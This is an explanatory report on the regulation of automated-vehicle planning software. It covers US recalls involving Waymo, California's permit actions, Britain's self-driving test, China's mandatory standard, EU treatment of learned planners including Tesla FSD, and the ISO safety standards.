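It is difficult to write an objective standard for a planner. An objective test might place cones across a lane 120 metres ahead of a car travelling at 100 km/h and require it to stop or merge without hitting anything. Two laboratories would get the same result, but it would apply only to that scene. A safety case can cover far more situations, but an assessor has to judge whether it is convincing. The United States voted for a global regulation built around safety cases, and it is unclear how much of that text could become a federal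 standard without new legislation.

NHTSA is putting $5 million into a three-year consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to develop performance standards. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects to the consortium's work replacing binding requirements made through the normal federal process. The objection has some merit, since industry standards are voluntary. NHTSA is also opening a docket to update its 2017 guidance for developers. According to Fischer, the topics include safety management systems, remote assistance, what to do after a crash, and encounters with the emergency services.

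NHTSA had already written to developers of driverless systems about the last of those topics, on 8 July. It said that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. It called this a "functional insufficiency", a shortcoming in what the system can do, and declined to treat it as a rare edge case. But it set no performance standard and could only ask developers to bring solutions to a meeting.

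Congress has not passed the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would create a federal framework for automated passenger vehicles and override state bans on deploying them. Lawmakers left it out of the large House transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which covers automated lorries and would require a safety case from their manufacturers. In August the Eno Center thought Congress was unlikely to pass separate legislation on passenger vehicles in the current session. The transport bill was still in dispute in mid-November, when campaigners were petitioning Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

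### How NHTSA handles a planning fault after the fact

For now, federal oversight of planners depends mostly on finding faults in vehicles already in use. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or level 2 driver assistance. Before that, the agency relied on the press, the police and volunteers for this information. In 2025 it narrowed the order to exclude crashes that seldom led to follow-up. From June to December that year, it received 517 reports involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up on reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency is now seeking a three-year renewal of its authority to collect the reports and is drafting a permanent rule.

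Crash reports miss planning faults that have not yet hurt anyone, such as failing to stop for a school bus. When an American school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, other drivers must stop because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation that October.

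Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes the defect as one that could cause a car to pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. This points to planning more than perception, because the car had apparently detected a reason to stop and then started again too early. Nothing in the car was broken in the usual sense, but American law allows NHTSA to treat such behaviour as a safety defect, just as it would a cracked brake line.

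Waymo changed the software and told the agency that every affected car had the new version by 17 November 2025. It filed the formal recall later, on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

But Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified took place after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

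That a "majority" of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public version of the filing omits the total. If there were 10 incidents in the three months before the update and 15 in the nine months after it, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate had halved. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per mile would have fallen further. The incidents show that the update did not eliminate the fault. The case also shows how long the process takes, since a full school year passed between the repair and the formal request for information on whether it had worked.

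### California's permits

States decide who may operate on their roads, and California uses that power more actively than the federal government uses its own. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the vehicles to the public. According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025 and had to report when the safety driver took control.

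The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, also oversees robotaxi companies. After the DMV approved a larger operating area and a new vehicle for Waymo, the commission approved the company's passenger safety plan in August 2026, updated to cover these changes (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

The DMV can also move a company back a stage. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, an error turned off the automated system in a car run by Pony.ai, a Chinese-American developer, and the car hit barriers in the road. NHTSA accepted the corrected code as sufficient for the three vehicles affected, but California restored the company's permit only on condition that it put a safety driver back in the car.

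New state rules in April 2026 opened the permit system to heavy lorries for the first time and updated the requirements for reporting data and dealing with emergency crews. The Teamsters (2026), a union that represents many lorry drivers, has asked a court to strike down the rules on lorries, arguing that the DMV adopted them through a flawed process. The union has jobs to protect, but it is plainly right that a planning error can do more harm in an 80,000-pound vehicle. A separate state law lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket.

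The clearest test of the state's powers involved a problem much like the motorway example. In spring 2026 Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a filing quoted in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, the company admitted that its vehicles in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". Waymo suspended freeway service on 19 May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles.

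Waymo later returned to the freeways, and the problem recurred. Three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a different freeway. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then also stopped using freeways in its other markets, where the order did not apply.

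The federal response came later in November, when Waymo filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, and was still developing a remedy when it filed. It isn't clear whether the November incidents had the same cause as those in spring. The public descriptions don't show whether the software missed a ramp sign, which is a perception failure, or continued past visible cones, which would be a planning failure.

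The California DMV took the cars off freeways without having to identify the fault. A permit covers particular roads and conditions, called the operational design domain, so the DMV could shrink that domain and leave the company to find the fault. In a recall, by contrast, the manufacturer has to identify a defect before it can repair it.

### Britain's authorisation test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, adds a decision about a vehicle's driving to the approval the vehicle already needs. That approval may in future include approval under Regulation No. 185. The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle for use on the roads only if it passes the Act's "self-driving test".

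To pass the test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody monitors it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, which rules out level 2 systems. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The minister applies the test to the places and circumstances in which the vehicle will drive itself, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for city streets.

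The Act leaves most of the meaning of "acceptably" to a statement of safety principles, which the minister must write after consultation and put before Parliament. In writing it, the minister must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for road safety in Great Britain to be better with these vehicles than it would be without them. The second aim covers all traffic, so it could count against a system that drives well itself but causes other people to crash, for example by braking hard whenever it detects a stray cone.

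Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", a person who may have to take over, and those without one will need a licensed operator. When self-driving results in an offence, the government can investigate the company, order it to correct the fault, fine it, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Inspectors with their own powers will study incidents to find the cause without assigning blame. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information.

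Ministers must make detailed regulations before any of this can happen. The Department for Transport began collecting evidence on the safety principles in June 2025 and set a target of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the minister will not apply the full self-driving test to a real vehicle before late 2027. The hardest part, deciding how to show that a planner matches a careful driver, has yet to be done. The department brought forward a separate permit scheme for taxi-like and bus-like services, with the first pilots planned for spring 2026.

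### China's mandatory standard

China has chosen a national technical standard with the force of law, GB 44721-2026. Its authorities issued the standard on 30 July 2026 and announced it in early August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, explains that a plain "GB" number marks a mandatory standard and that companies may not make, sell or import products that do not comply. The standard replaces a recommended one from 2024. It covers cars, buses and goods vehicles with level 3 or level 4 systems, but not automated parking.

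The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which led the work on the Chinese standard, says that it covers the core technical requirements of GTR No. 26. The two texts are very similar. Both require a safety management system and a safety file, rule out unreasonable risk, and use a qualified and attentive driver as the benchmark. The Chinese standard also specifies when the system must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre, and requires clear signals when automated driving is ready, active or ending.

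At Level 3, the vehicle must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must perform the minimum-risk manoeuvre itself, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits to users elsewhere as well as in the printed manual, for example on the vehicle's display.

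The larger difference from the UN text is in testing. The UN text leaves confirmatory tests up to each country, whereas in China independent laboratories will run them on tracks, on roads and in simulation, after checking the manufacturer's organisation and its safety file. The ministry's statement, reprinted in Legal Daily as *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), describes a uniform set of test scenarios as one of the standard's innovations. A uniform set would address the American carmakers' complaint about an undefined number of scenarios, but developers could tune their planners to it, so manufacturers will have to use the safety file to show that their systems are safe in all other scenarios.

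A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which the legislature first considered in August 2026, would also require an automated vehicle to pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before it could be produced or imported. If a car broke those rules while driving itself, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation. A company that claimed the automated function was not involved would have to prove it. Authorities could order a company to suspend a risky function. Both the revision and the standard that would set out the test are still drafts.

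In December 2025, without waiting for any of this, the ministry gave conditional approval to China's first level 3 cars, a Deepal from Changan and an Arcfox from BAIC. The Deepal could drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Neither approval would have covered the car in the motorway example, which was travelling at 100 km/h. Companies connected with the two manufacturers were to operate the cars, so private buyers could not simply switch the function on. Restricting the speeds and roads made the decision easier, because the ministry could limit the consequences of a mistake without first settling how safe the planner was in general.

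The table sets the regimes side by side. The British and Chinese entries describe schemes that had yet to take effect in December 2026.

| Regime | Who decides, and when | Main evidence | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The manufacturer, before sale; NHTSA only if the vehicle needs an exemption | Certification to equipment standards; crash reports once in use | Investigation, recall, then possibly a query into whether the remedy worked |
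| California | The DMV, at each permit stage; the utilities commission for passenger services | Test record, permit application, passenger safety plan | The DMV restricts or suspends the permit, or requires a safety driver again |
| Britain | The Secretary of State, before use | The self-driving test, read with the statement of safety principles | Compliance orders, fines, or a change to the authorisation or its withdrawal |
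| China | The industry ministry, before sale | Company audit, safety file and independent tests | Recall; a draft law would let authorities suspend or ban the function |

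## How vehicle regulations treat planners that learn from data

The UN rules of June 2026 set the same requirements for driving and for the manufacturer's safety management whether a planner is built from written rules or trained on recorded driving. Lawyers and engineers call this technology neutrality. Sidley notes that the draft GTR mandated no specific technology, and the law firm Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes Regulation No. 185 in the same terms. At the unmarked lane closure, the car has to slow down and merge safely whether an engineer wrote a rule about cones or a model learned to do so from human drivers. But the manufacturer's evidence will be very different in the two cases.

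In December 2025 two industry bodies, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for European suppliers, submitted a paper clarifying the draft's "statement on use of artificial intelligence" (ADS-17-14/Rev.2, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the papers related to the draft GTR). The statement evidently did not lead to separate requirements for learned planners, because Japan was still asking in October 2026 whether end-to-end systems should have any. These planners must still meet the general requirements, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a bad merge on the grounds that nobody understands the model.

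### Is neutrality enough?

The argument for treating all planners alike runs roughly as follows:

1. What a vehicle does can hurt people, and the way its software reached the decision makes no difference to them.
2. Assessors can judge what the vehicle does from outside, using tests and the safety case.
3. Audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after sale catch what the tests miss.
4. Rules written for one technology go out of date, or keep better designs off the road.
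5. So separate rules for learned planners would add cost and delay without making anyone safer.

Few would dispute the point about harm, and the worry about outdated rules is well founded, but the argument depends on whether outsiders can judge the software's behaviour. An expert from Russia put an early version of the argument to the UN working party on automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the expert reasoned that AI is software and software is a design feature, so regulators should not write design requirements for it. The expert also said that the performance of AI systems is impossible to verify, and suggested dealing with the risks in the audit. If performance can't be verified, performance rules are of little use and regulators have to rely almost entirely on auditors.

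Auditors may not be ready to assess how companies develop AI. In March 2025 Britain and Germany proposed a UN group on AI, partly because approval authorities and the testing organisations that help them "lack a frame of reference" for such audits, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group was to review the literature and write guidance on good practice before anyone considered further work. The EU's representative insisted that this should not rule out binding requirements later.

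Those who want specific rules start from how learned planners differ from other planners. Japan's October paper lists three differences for end-to-end systems: people can see little of how the system decides, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

The opacity of a learned planner weakens the safety case. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car slows whenever it cannot find a gap. With a rule-based planner, it can show the assessor the rule and the test results. With an end-to-end system, it may have only test results, so it needs many more of them.

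Reproducibility is a subtler problem. A trained model with fixed parameters will normally give the same output for the same input, but two runs on a test track never supply quite the same input. The model may react to a small change that no engineer knew mattered, such as the angle of the sun or a cone placed five centimetres further left. A planner that fails in one of every 50 approaches to a lane closure has a 98% chance of passing a single test and an 82% chance of passing ten in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 50, a tester needs 149 runs without a failure, which is easy in simulation but tedious on a track. Still, this is mainly a reason to repeat tests, and it applies to any planner whose results vary from run to run.

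After an accident, investigators want to know whether the car failed to detect a hazard, such as traffic cones, or detected it and kept going. With an end-to-end system, even the maker may not be able to tell clearly. Engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the model and remove one object at a time, such as a parked truck, to see whether the decision changes. This works only if the car stored enough sensor data, so a rule on data recording would probably help investigators more than a rule on model design.

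The best reason to treat learned planners differently is that retraining can affect situations it wasn't meant to change. When an engineer edits a written rule about cones, colleagues can usually list the situations it affects. But retraining a model on extra footage of roadworks changes parameters it also uses at roundabouts and pedestrian crossings, so its performance there can get worse unintentionally. A regulator who reviews the update only as a small fix for roadworks could miss this.

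One defense of neutrality is that although all of this makes evidence harder to produce, the burden already lies with the manufacturer, and an authority can refuse approval if it finds the evidence unconvincing. This is reasonable as long as authorities know what convincing evidence for a learned planner looks like, but Britain and Germany doubted that they did.

### The Japanese and Dutch proposals

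Japan presented its approach to end-to-end systems at a meeting in Sydney in early October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, governments would identify the key issues with these systems, then discuss and organise them, including possible requirements specific to such systems, and finally consider amending the text. In its paper, Japan credits end-to-end systems with flexible responses to traffic and lower deployment costs, because they depend less on high-definition maps. The proposal commits nobody to a rule, so it is easy to support but gives manufacturers little idea of what to expect.

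A Dutch proposal dated 22 October would regulate the manufacturer instead of the AI model. It would add an AI management system to the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Manufacturers would need controlled processes for training data, model development, validation, model changes and monitoring in use. The proposal draws on existing ISO standards and is meant to avoid product-specific AI tests.

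This would give auditors the frame of reference they lack, and it fits the rest of the UN approach. But it shares a weakness that American carmakers see in safety management systems, which is that good processes do not guarantee a minimum level of performance. It is more troubling that the Dutch count it as an advantage that authorities would not have to re-approve model updates. If retraining can make a planner worse in unrelated situations, an outside check is most useful after an update. An audited process might catch the problem, but the public would depend on the company's own tests being broad enough.

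Neither idea will become binding soon. The second phase of the UN work has a mandate and a plan, and its working group scheduled its first session for December 2026 in The Hague. According to GlobalAutoRegs, intermediate drafts are due by January 2028. Even if those drafts included rules on end-to-end systems, the rules would not take effect until late 2028 or early 2029, after a vote and the six-month objection period.

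Britain has set out initial ideas for approving an automated driving system as a separate technical unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. A supplier could then have its software assessed once and sell it to several carmakers. However, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear, according to the British paper. Both risks seem greater for a learned planner, because the carmaker may never see the data used to train it.

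### Updates, retraining and learning on the road

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to run an audited system for managing software updates. Before each release, the manufacturer must determine whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer goes back to the authority, which can extend the existing approval or ask for new tests. The approved software carries an identification number so an inspector can tell which version is in a car.

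This works well for a change such as a new dashboard font, but it is harder to apply to a planner, because the authority approved the driving behaviour itself. The World Forum (WP.29) paper *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that updates to AI functions should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. It is difficult to judge which changes are significant. For example, a retrained model that merges half a second earlier might be safer, or might cut off more vehicles. In May 2026 the UN group listed "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so manufacturers and authorities will have to decide individual cases without an agreed threshold.

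When the UN working party discussed FIA's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' representative accepted that a new version of approval-relevant AI software is itself subject to approval. On that view, a car that adjusted its own planner while its owner drove it would create an unapproved version each time it learned something. Ten thousand such cars would soon run ten thousand different planners, and one identification number could not describe them all. So approved driving functions cannot, in practice, learn in use, even without an explicit ban. Manufacturers may still collect data from customers' cars, retrain centrally and release one new version, because an authority can assess that version before it reaches the road.

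### The EU AI Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle law

Carmakers do not have to meet the strict requirements for "high-risk" AI in the EU's AI Act of 2024 directly when they use a learned planner. Those requirements cover safety components of many regulated products, which would seem to include such a planner. But Article 2(2) exempts products under the laws listed in Section B of Annex I from most of the Act, and that list includes the EU's main vehicle laws, Regulations (EU) 2018/858 and 2019/2144.

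The Act's high-risk requirements cover risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They affect cars indirectly, because the Act amended both vehicle laws so that the European Commission must take them into account when it writes certain later rules on AI safety components, for example when it next revises its rules for fully automated vehicles. This duty does not alter Regulation No. 185, which governments negotiate in Geneva.

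The human oversight requirement in Article 14 fits cars awkwardly. Systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, understand their limits, and override or stop them. The driver of a level 2 car already does something like this, but a level 3 user may be watching a film, and a level 4 car may be empty. Article 14 partly allows for this, since the oversight should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The Commission has further leeway because it need only "take into account" the requirement. It could reasonably conclude that a car that can stop safely by itself needs less human oversight than one that cannot. Britain and Germany had such mismatches in mind when they warned that general AI laws might not suit vehicles.

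In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products until August 2028 at the latest. The delay would have little effect on planners, because Article 2(2) already exempts carmakers from those duties.

### Tesla's system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best European test so far of how technology-neutral rules work for a learned system. FSD is an end-to-end system. Despite its original name, it is only level 2 driver assistance, so Regulation No. 171 applies instead of No. 185.

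The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment. It relied on Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict, describe measures that make the vehicle at least as safe as the rules would, and prove this with test results. Such an approval is valid only in the country that grants it, and in any others that choose to recognise it, until the Commission authorises it for the whole EU after a vote by member states. Ford's hands-off motorway system was also approved under Article 39.

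Regulation No. 171 does not ban neural networks. But two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), conclude in their presentation *ADAS L2 developments* that end-to-end systems "cannot fully fulfil" the current framework. They give two reasons: engineers sometimes cannot practically hold such a system to specific limits, and traditional tests assume a repeatability that it lacks.

In *Article 39*, its published evidence, Tesla attributes its request for five exemptions to a mismatch between its network's "continuous probabilistic optimization" and deterministic rules. Two would let the car start manoeuvres by itself without asking for hands on the wheel, one on motorways and one on other roads. The other three would allow sharper cornering, speeds above the detected limit when traffic is moving faster, and manoeuvres regardless of warnings about the driver's attention.

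Most of these requests concern behaviour that could also be useful in a rule-based system. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), treats hands-off driving and flexible speed as departures in themselves, but says some other exemptions exist because the law assumes separate functions, while FSD works as a single whole. Tesla has since accepted tighter numerical limits. According to Jakobi, drivers may now set the system, renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, to exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, and must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. So a learned system can operate within some fixed limits, though a limit in the wrong place may make it drive worse.

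Tesla's main evidence comes from North America, where cars using FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic density, time of day or difficult situations such as construction zones. If drivers switch FSD off when it starts to snow, those harder miles count as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer by comparison. RDW warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable.

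The European evidence is more relevant but more limited. Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance. By the rule of three, that is compatible with one such collision every 264,000 miles. Drivers could also intervene, so the figure reflects the driver and the software together. In fixed-route tests across six cities, Tesla reports no safety-critical events and a 98.9% pass rate in 6,974 roundabout tests, or about 77 failures.

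RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and an independent check of Tesla's statistics. RDW compared European test cars running FSD with recent Teslas without it, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. The process also included a company-wide safety audit and an assessment of Tesla's simulation tools, much like the approach in Regulation No. 185.

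Outsiders cannot check most of this. In April, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, sent RDW nine questions. *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (ETSC, 2026) asked for evidence of benefits beyond those of compulsory emergency braking and lane-keeping, and for the effect of hands-off driving on reaction times. RDW cites commercial confidentiality, and *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. ETSC also noted a June Reuters report that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. The Dutch minister refused to pause the approval but promised to consider sharing RDW's research with parliament, according to Dutch News' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

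RDW's wording became more cautious. In April it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June "at least as safe as" them. The later phrase is easier to defend and close to what Article 39 requires. RDW also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. By June nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but how encouraging depends on which incidents RDW considers relevant.

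Other authorities were divided over the same approval. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had recognised it by 12 June, and twelve countries had done so by early December. Sweden's transport authority urged rejection unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla’s self-driving software*). Germany's transport minister backed fast approval in October, but Germany had not recognised the system by early December. In June, Traficom was positive overall but wanted to know whether drivers could recover from a sudden mistake on a slippery road when they first have to get their hands back on a moving wheel. It also pointed out that a deep-learning system may perform poorly in situations it was not trained for.

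Under the update process, RDW then assessed and approved the changes to speed and steering before Tesla could send the new version to customers. Jakobi reports that the Commission expects further technical changes before any EU-wide approval. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported a delay, and a committee of member states may now vote on 15 December. Approval needs at least 15 countries that together have 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

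If it passes and the Commission authorises the exemption, the Commission must then adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer, not just Tesla, could use the same technology without asking for an exemption.

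## Engineering standards for learned planners

Britain and Germany complained that approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing AI. The regulations don't provide one, but engineers have spent several years working on technical standards that might. Six of these standards are relevant to learned planners.

| Standard | Question it deals with | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if a component fails? | Second, 2018; third at working-draft stage |
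| ISO 21448 | What if nothing fails but the car still drives badly? | First, June 2022; study of a new working draft began in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | What must the maker show about an AI component? | First, December 2024; marked for revision |
| IEEE 2846 | What may the car assume about other road users? | 2022, with a 2025 amendment |
| UL 4600 | How does the whole safety argument work with no human driver? | Third, March 2023 |
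| ISO/TS 5083 | How does it work for level 3 and level 4 features? | First, April 2025; marked for revision |

Like J3016, all six are voluntary, though a carmaker may require its suppliers by contract to follow one. A manufacturer can also offer work done to these standards as evidence in the safety case that Regulation No. 185 requires, but an authority need not accept it. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 rank below full International Standards because ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, uses the PAS and TS formats where practice is still developing.

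### ISO 26262: what if a component fails?

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means protection against malfunctions such as a failed sensor, a corrupted memory cell or a programming bug. Its software volume, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when it works as built.

The work starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation. They rate the severity of the likely injuries (S0 to S3), how often the car is in that situation (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (C0 to C3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the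 table that assigns the levels, which is equivalent to adding the three ratings. As long as no rating is zero, a sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A steering fault that swerves the car at motorway speed might score 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes it ASIL D.

The rating depends partly on the person in the car. If an attentive driver can normally correct the swerve, controllability drops to 2 and the fault to ASIL C. A level 3 user who is watching a film can't correct it. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, expect growing automation to raise the ASIL of some systems for this reason.

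A higher level requires more rigorous work at every stage of software development, from writing safety requirements through designing the architecture and coding individual units to testing the assembled software. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025) cites a clause that also requires engineers to be able to trace each software safety requirement to the design. For example, if the car must start braking within 0.3 seconds of detecting a stationary vehicle in its lane, an engineer working on a rule-based planner can point to the function that implements this requirement and the test that checks it.

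A learned planner breaks that chain. Its braking for the parked truck depends on millions of numbers that training adjusted together, and no engineer wrote any of them to satisfy the requirement. An assessor could review every line of the program that runs the network, find no mistakes, and still not know whether the car will brake. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) gives a related reason for the poor fit: ISO 26262 suits components whose failure modes engineers can list. The standard's vocabulary is also awkward to apply. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, has one annex on the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning and another on how to identify a "software unit" inside a neural network.

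The third edition of ISO 26262 may close some of these gaps. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Omnex, lists machine learning validation and handover to the driver among the subjects the committees need to address. The post estimates that the edition will be published in the second quarter of 2028, though standards are often delayed.

ISO 26262 still applies to a car with a learned planner, because the planner runs on a computer that can overheat and sends commands to brakes that can leak. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the division proposed in ISO/PAS 8800, in which ISO 26262 continues to cover the vehicle function as a whole and its conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its trained models.

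### ISO 21448: what if nothing fails but the car still drives badly?

A self-driving car can hit traffic cones even if its hardware is faultless and its code has no bugs. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this possibility. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. Some of these are gaps in the specification, such as having no rule for what the car should do when traffic ahead drifts left for no visible reason. Others are shortfalls in performance, such as a model that can recognize cones but misses them in low sun. NHTSA used the term "functional insufficiency" in its July letter to developers.

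Engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun, that turn an insufficiency into a hazard. If the resulting harm could be more than trivial and people could not easily avoid it, they estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. One common criterion is that the new system must be at least as good as whatever it replaces. They then turn the criterion into targets for particular types of scenario and test the system against those targets.

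Abbaspour and colleagues show how the two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same event. In their example, a hands-off driving feature mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and invites the driver to let go of the wheel. Under ISO 26262, severity, exposure and controllability are each rated 2. The sum is 6, so the feature needs only quality management, and the supervising driver is responsible for the rest. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings trigger a full assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that this risk turns out to be too high, so the example doesn't establish how dangerous such a feature is, but it does show that a low ASIL is a poor indicator of how safely an AI component will behave.

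ISO 21448 addresses behaviour and treats traceability as merely "desirable", so it fits a learned planner much better than ISO 26262 does. Finding the triggering conditions is the hard part, because engineers can guess that low sun matters but are unlikely to guess every small change that disrupts a trained model.

### ISO/PAS 8800: what must the maker show about an AI component?

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both older standards to AI and applies to any vehicle function, including planning. According to its introduction, ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. The document instead gives principles for building an argument specific to each project.

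For the unmarked lane closure, the process could run as follows:

1. Engineers start from a requirement on the whole vehicle, such as not hitting stationary vehicles in a closed lane, and derive one for the planner. It might have to start slowing at least 125 metres away.
2. From that they derive requirements for the training data, which must include closures at night, in rain and without signs, as well as some where the car merges late. They record the links in both directions, so an assessor can start from either the requirement or the data.
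3. They test the model by itself on closures they kept out of training, then test it again in the vehicle.
4. They trace failures to causes, which may include missing data, and revise the data, the model or the requirement.
5. After release they monitor the fleet, and they approve the model again whenever they retrain it.

The re-approval in step 5 is relevant to the Dutch proposal to let manufacturers update models without returning to the authority. A voluntary document can make re-approval part of a company's own process, but it can't require an authority to review the update.

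Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the derivation with figures for a module that detects whether the car is still inside its operational design domain. The module must classify correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% limit would permit 1,800 errors while the hourly limit permits one. Abbaspour and colleagues offer these figures only as a proof of concept, but a manufacturer would have to decide whether to count errors per image, per hour or per kilometre before anyone could test the requirement. They also require the car to alert the driver and begin slowing within 100 milliseconds when the module's confidence drops below 0.80. This requirement resembles an uncertainty-triggered handover, and it helps only if low confidence predicts errors.

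*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares standards and finds ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on the risks of machine learning. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for specifying what to achieve but not how to verify or measure the results, a gap that matters for planners. For instance, manufacturers must generate artificial edge cases, but the document does not prescribe how.

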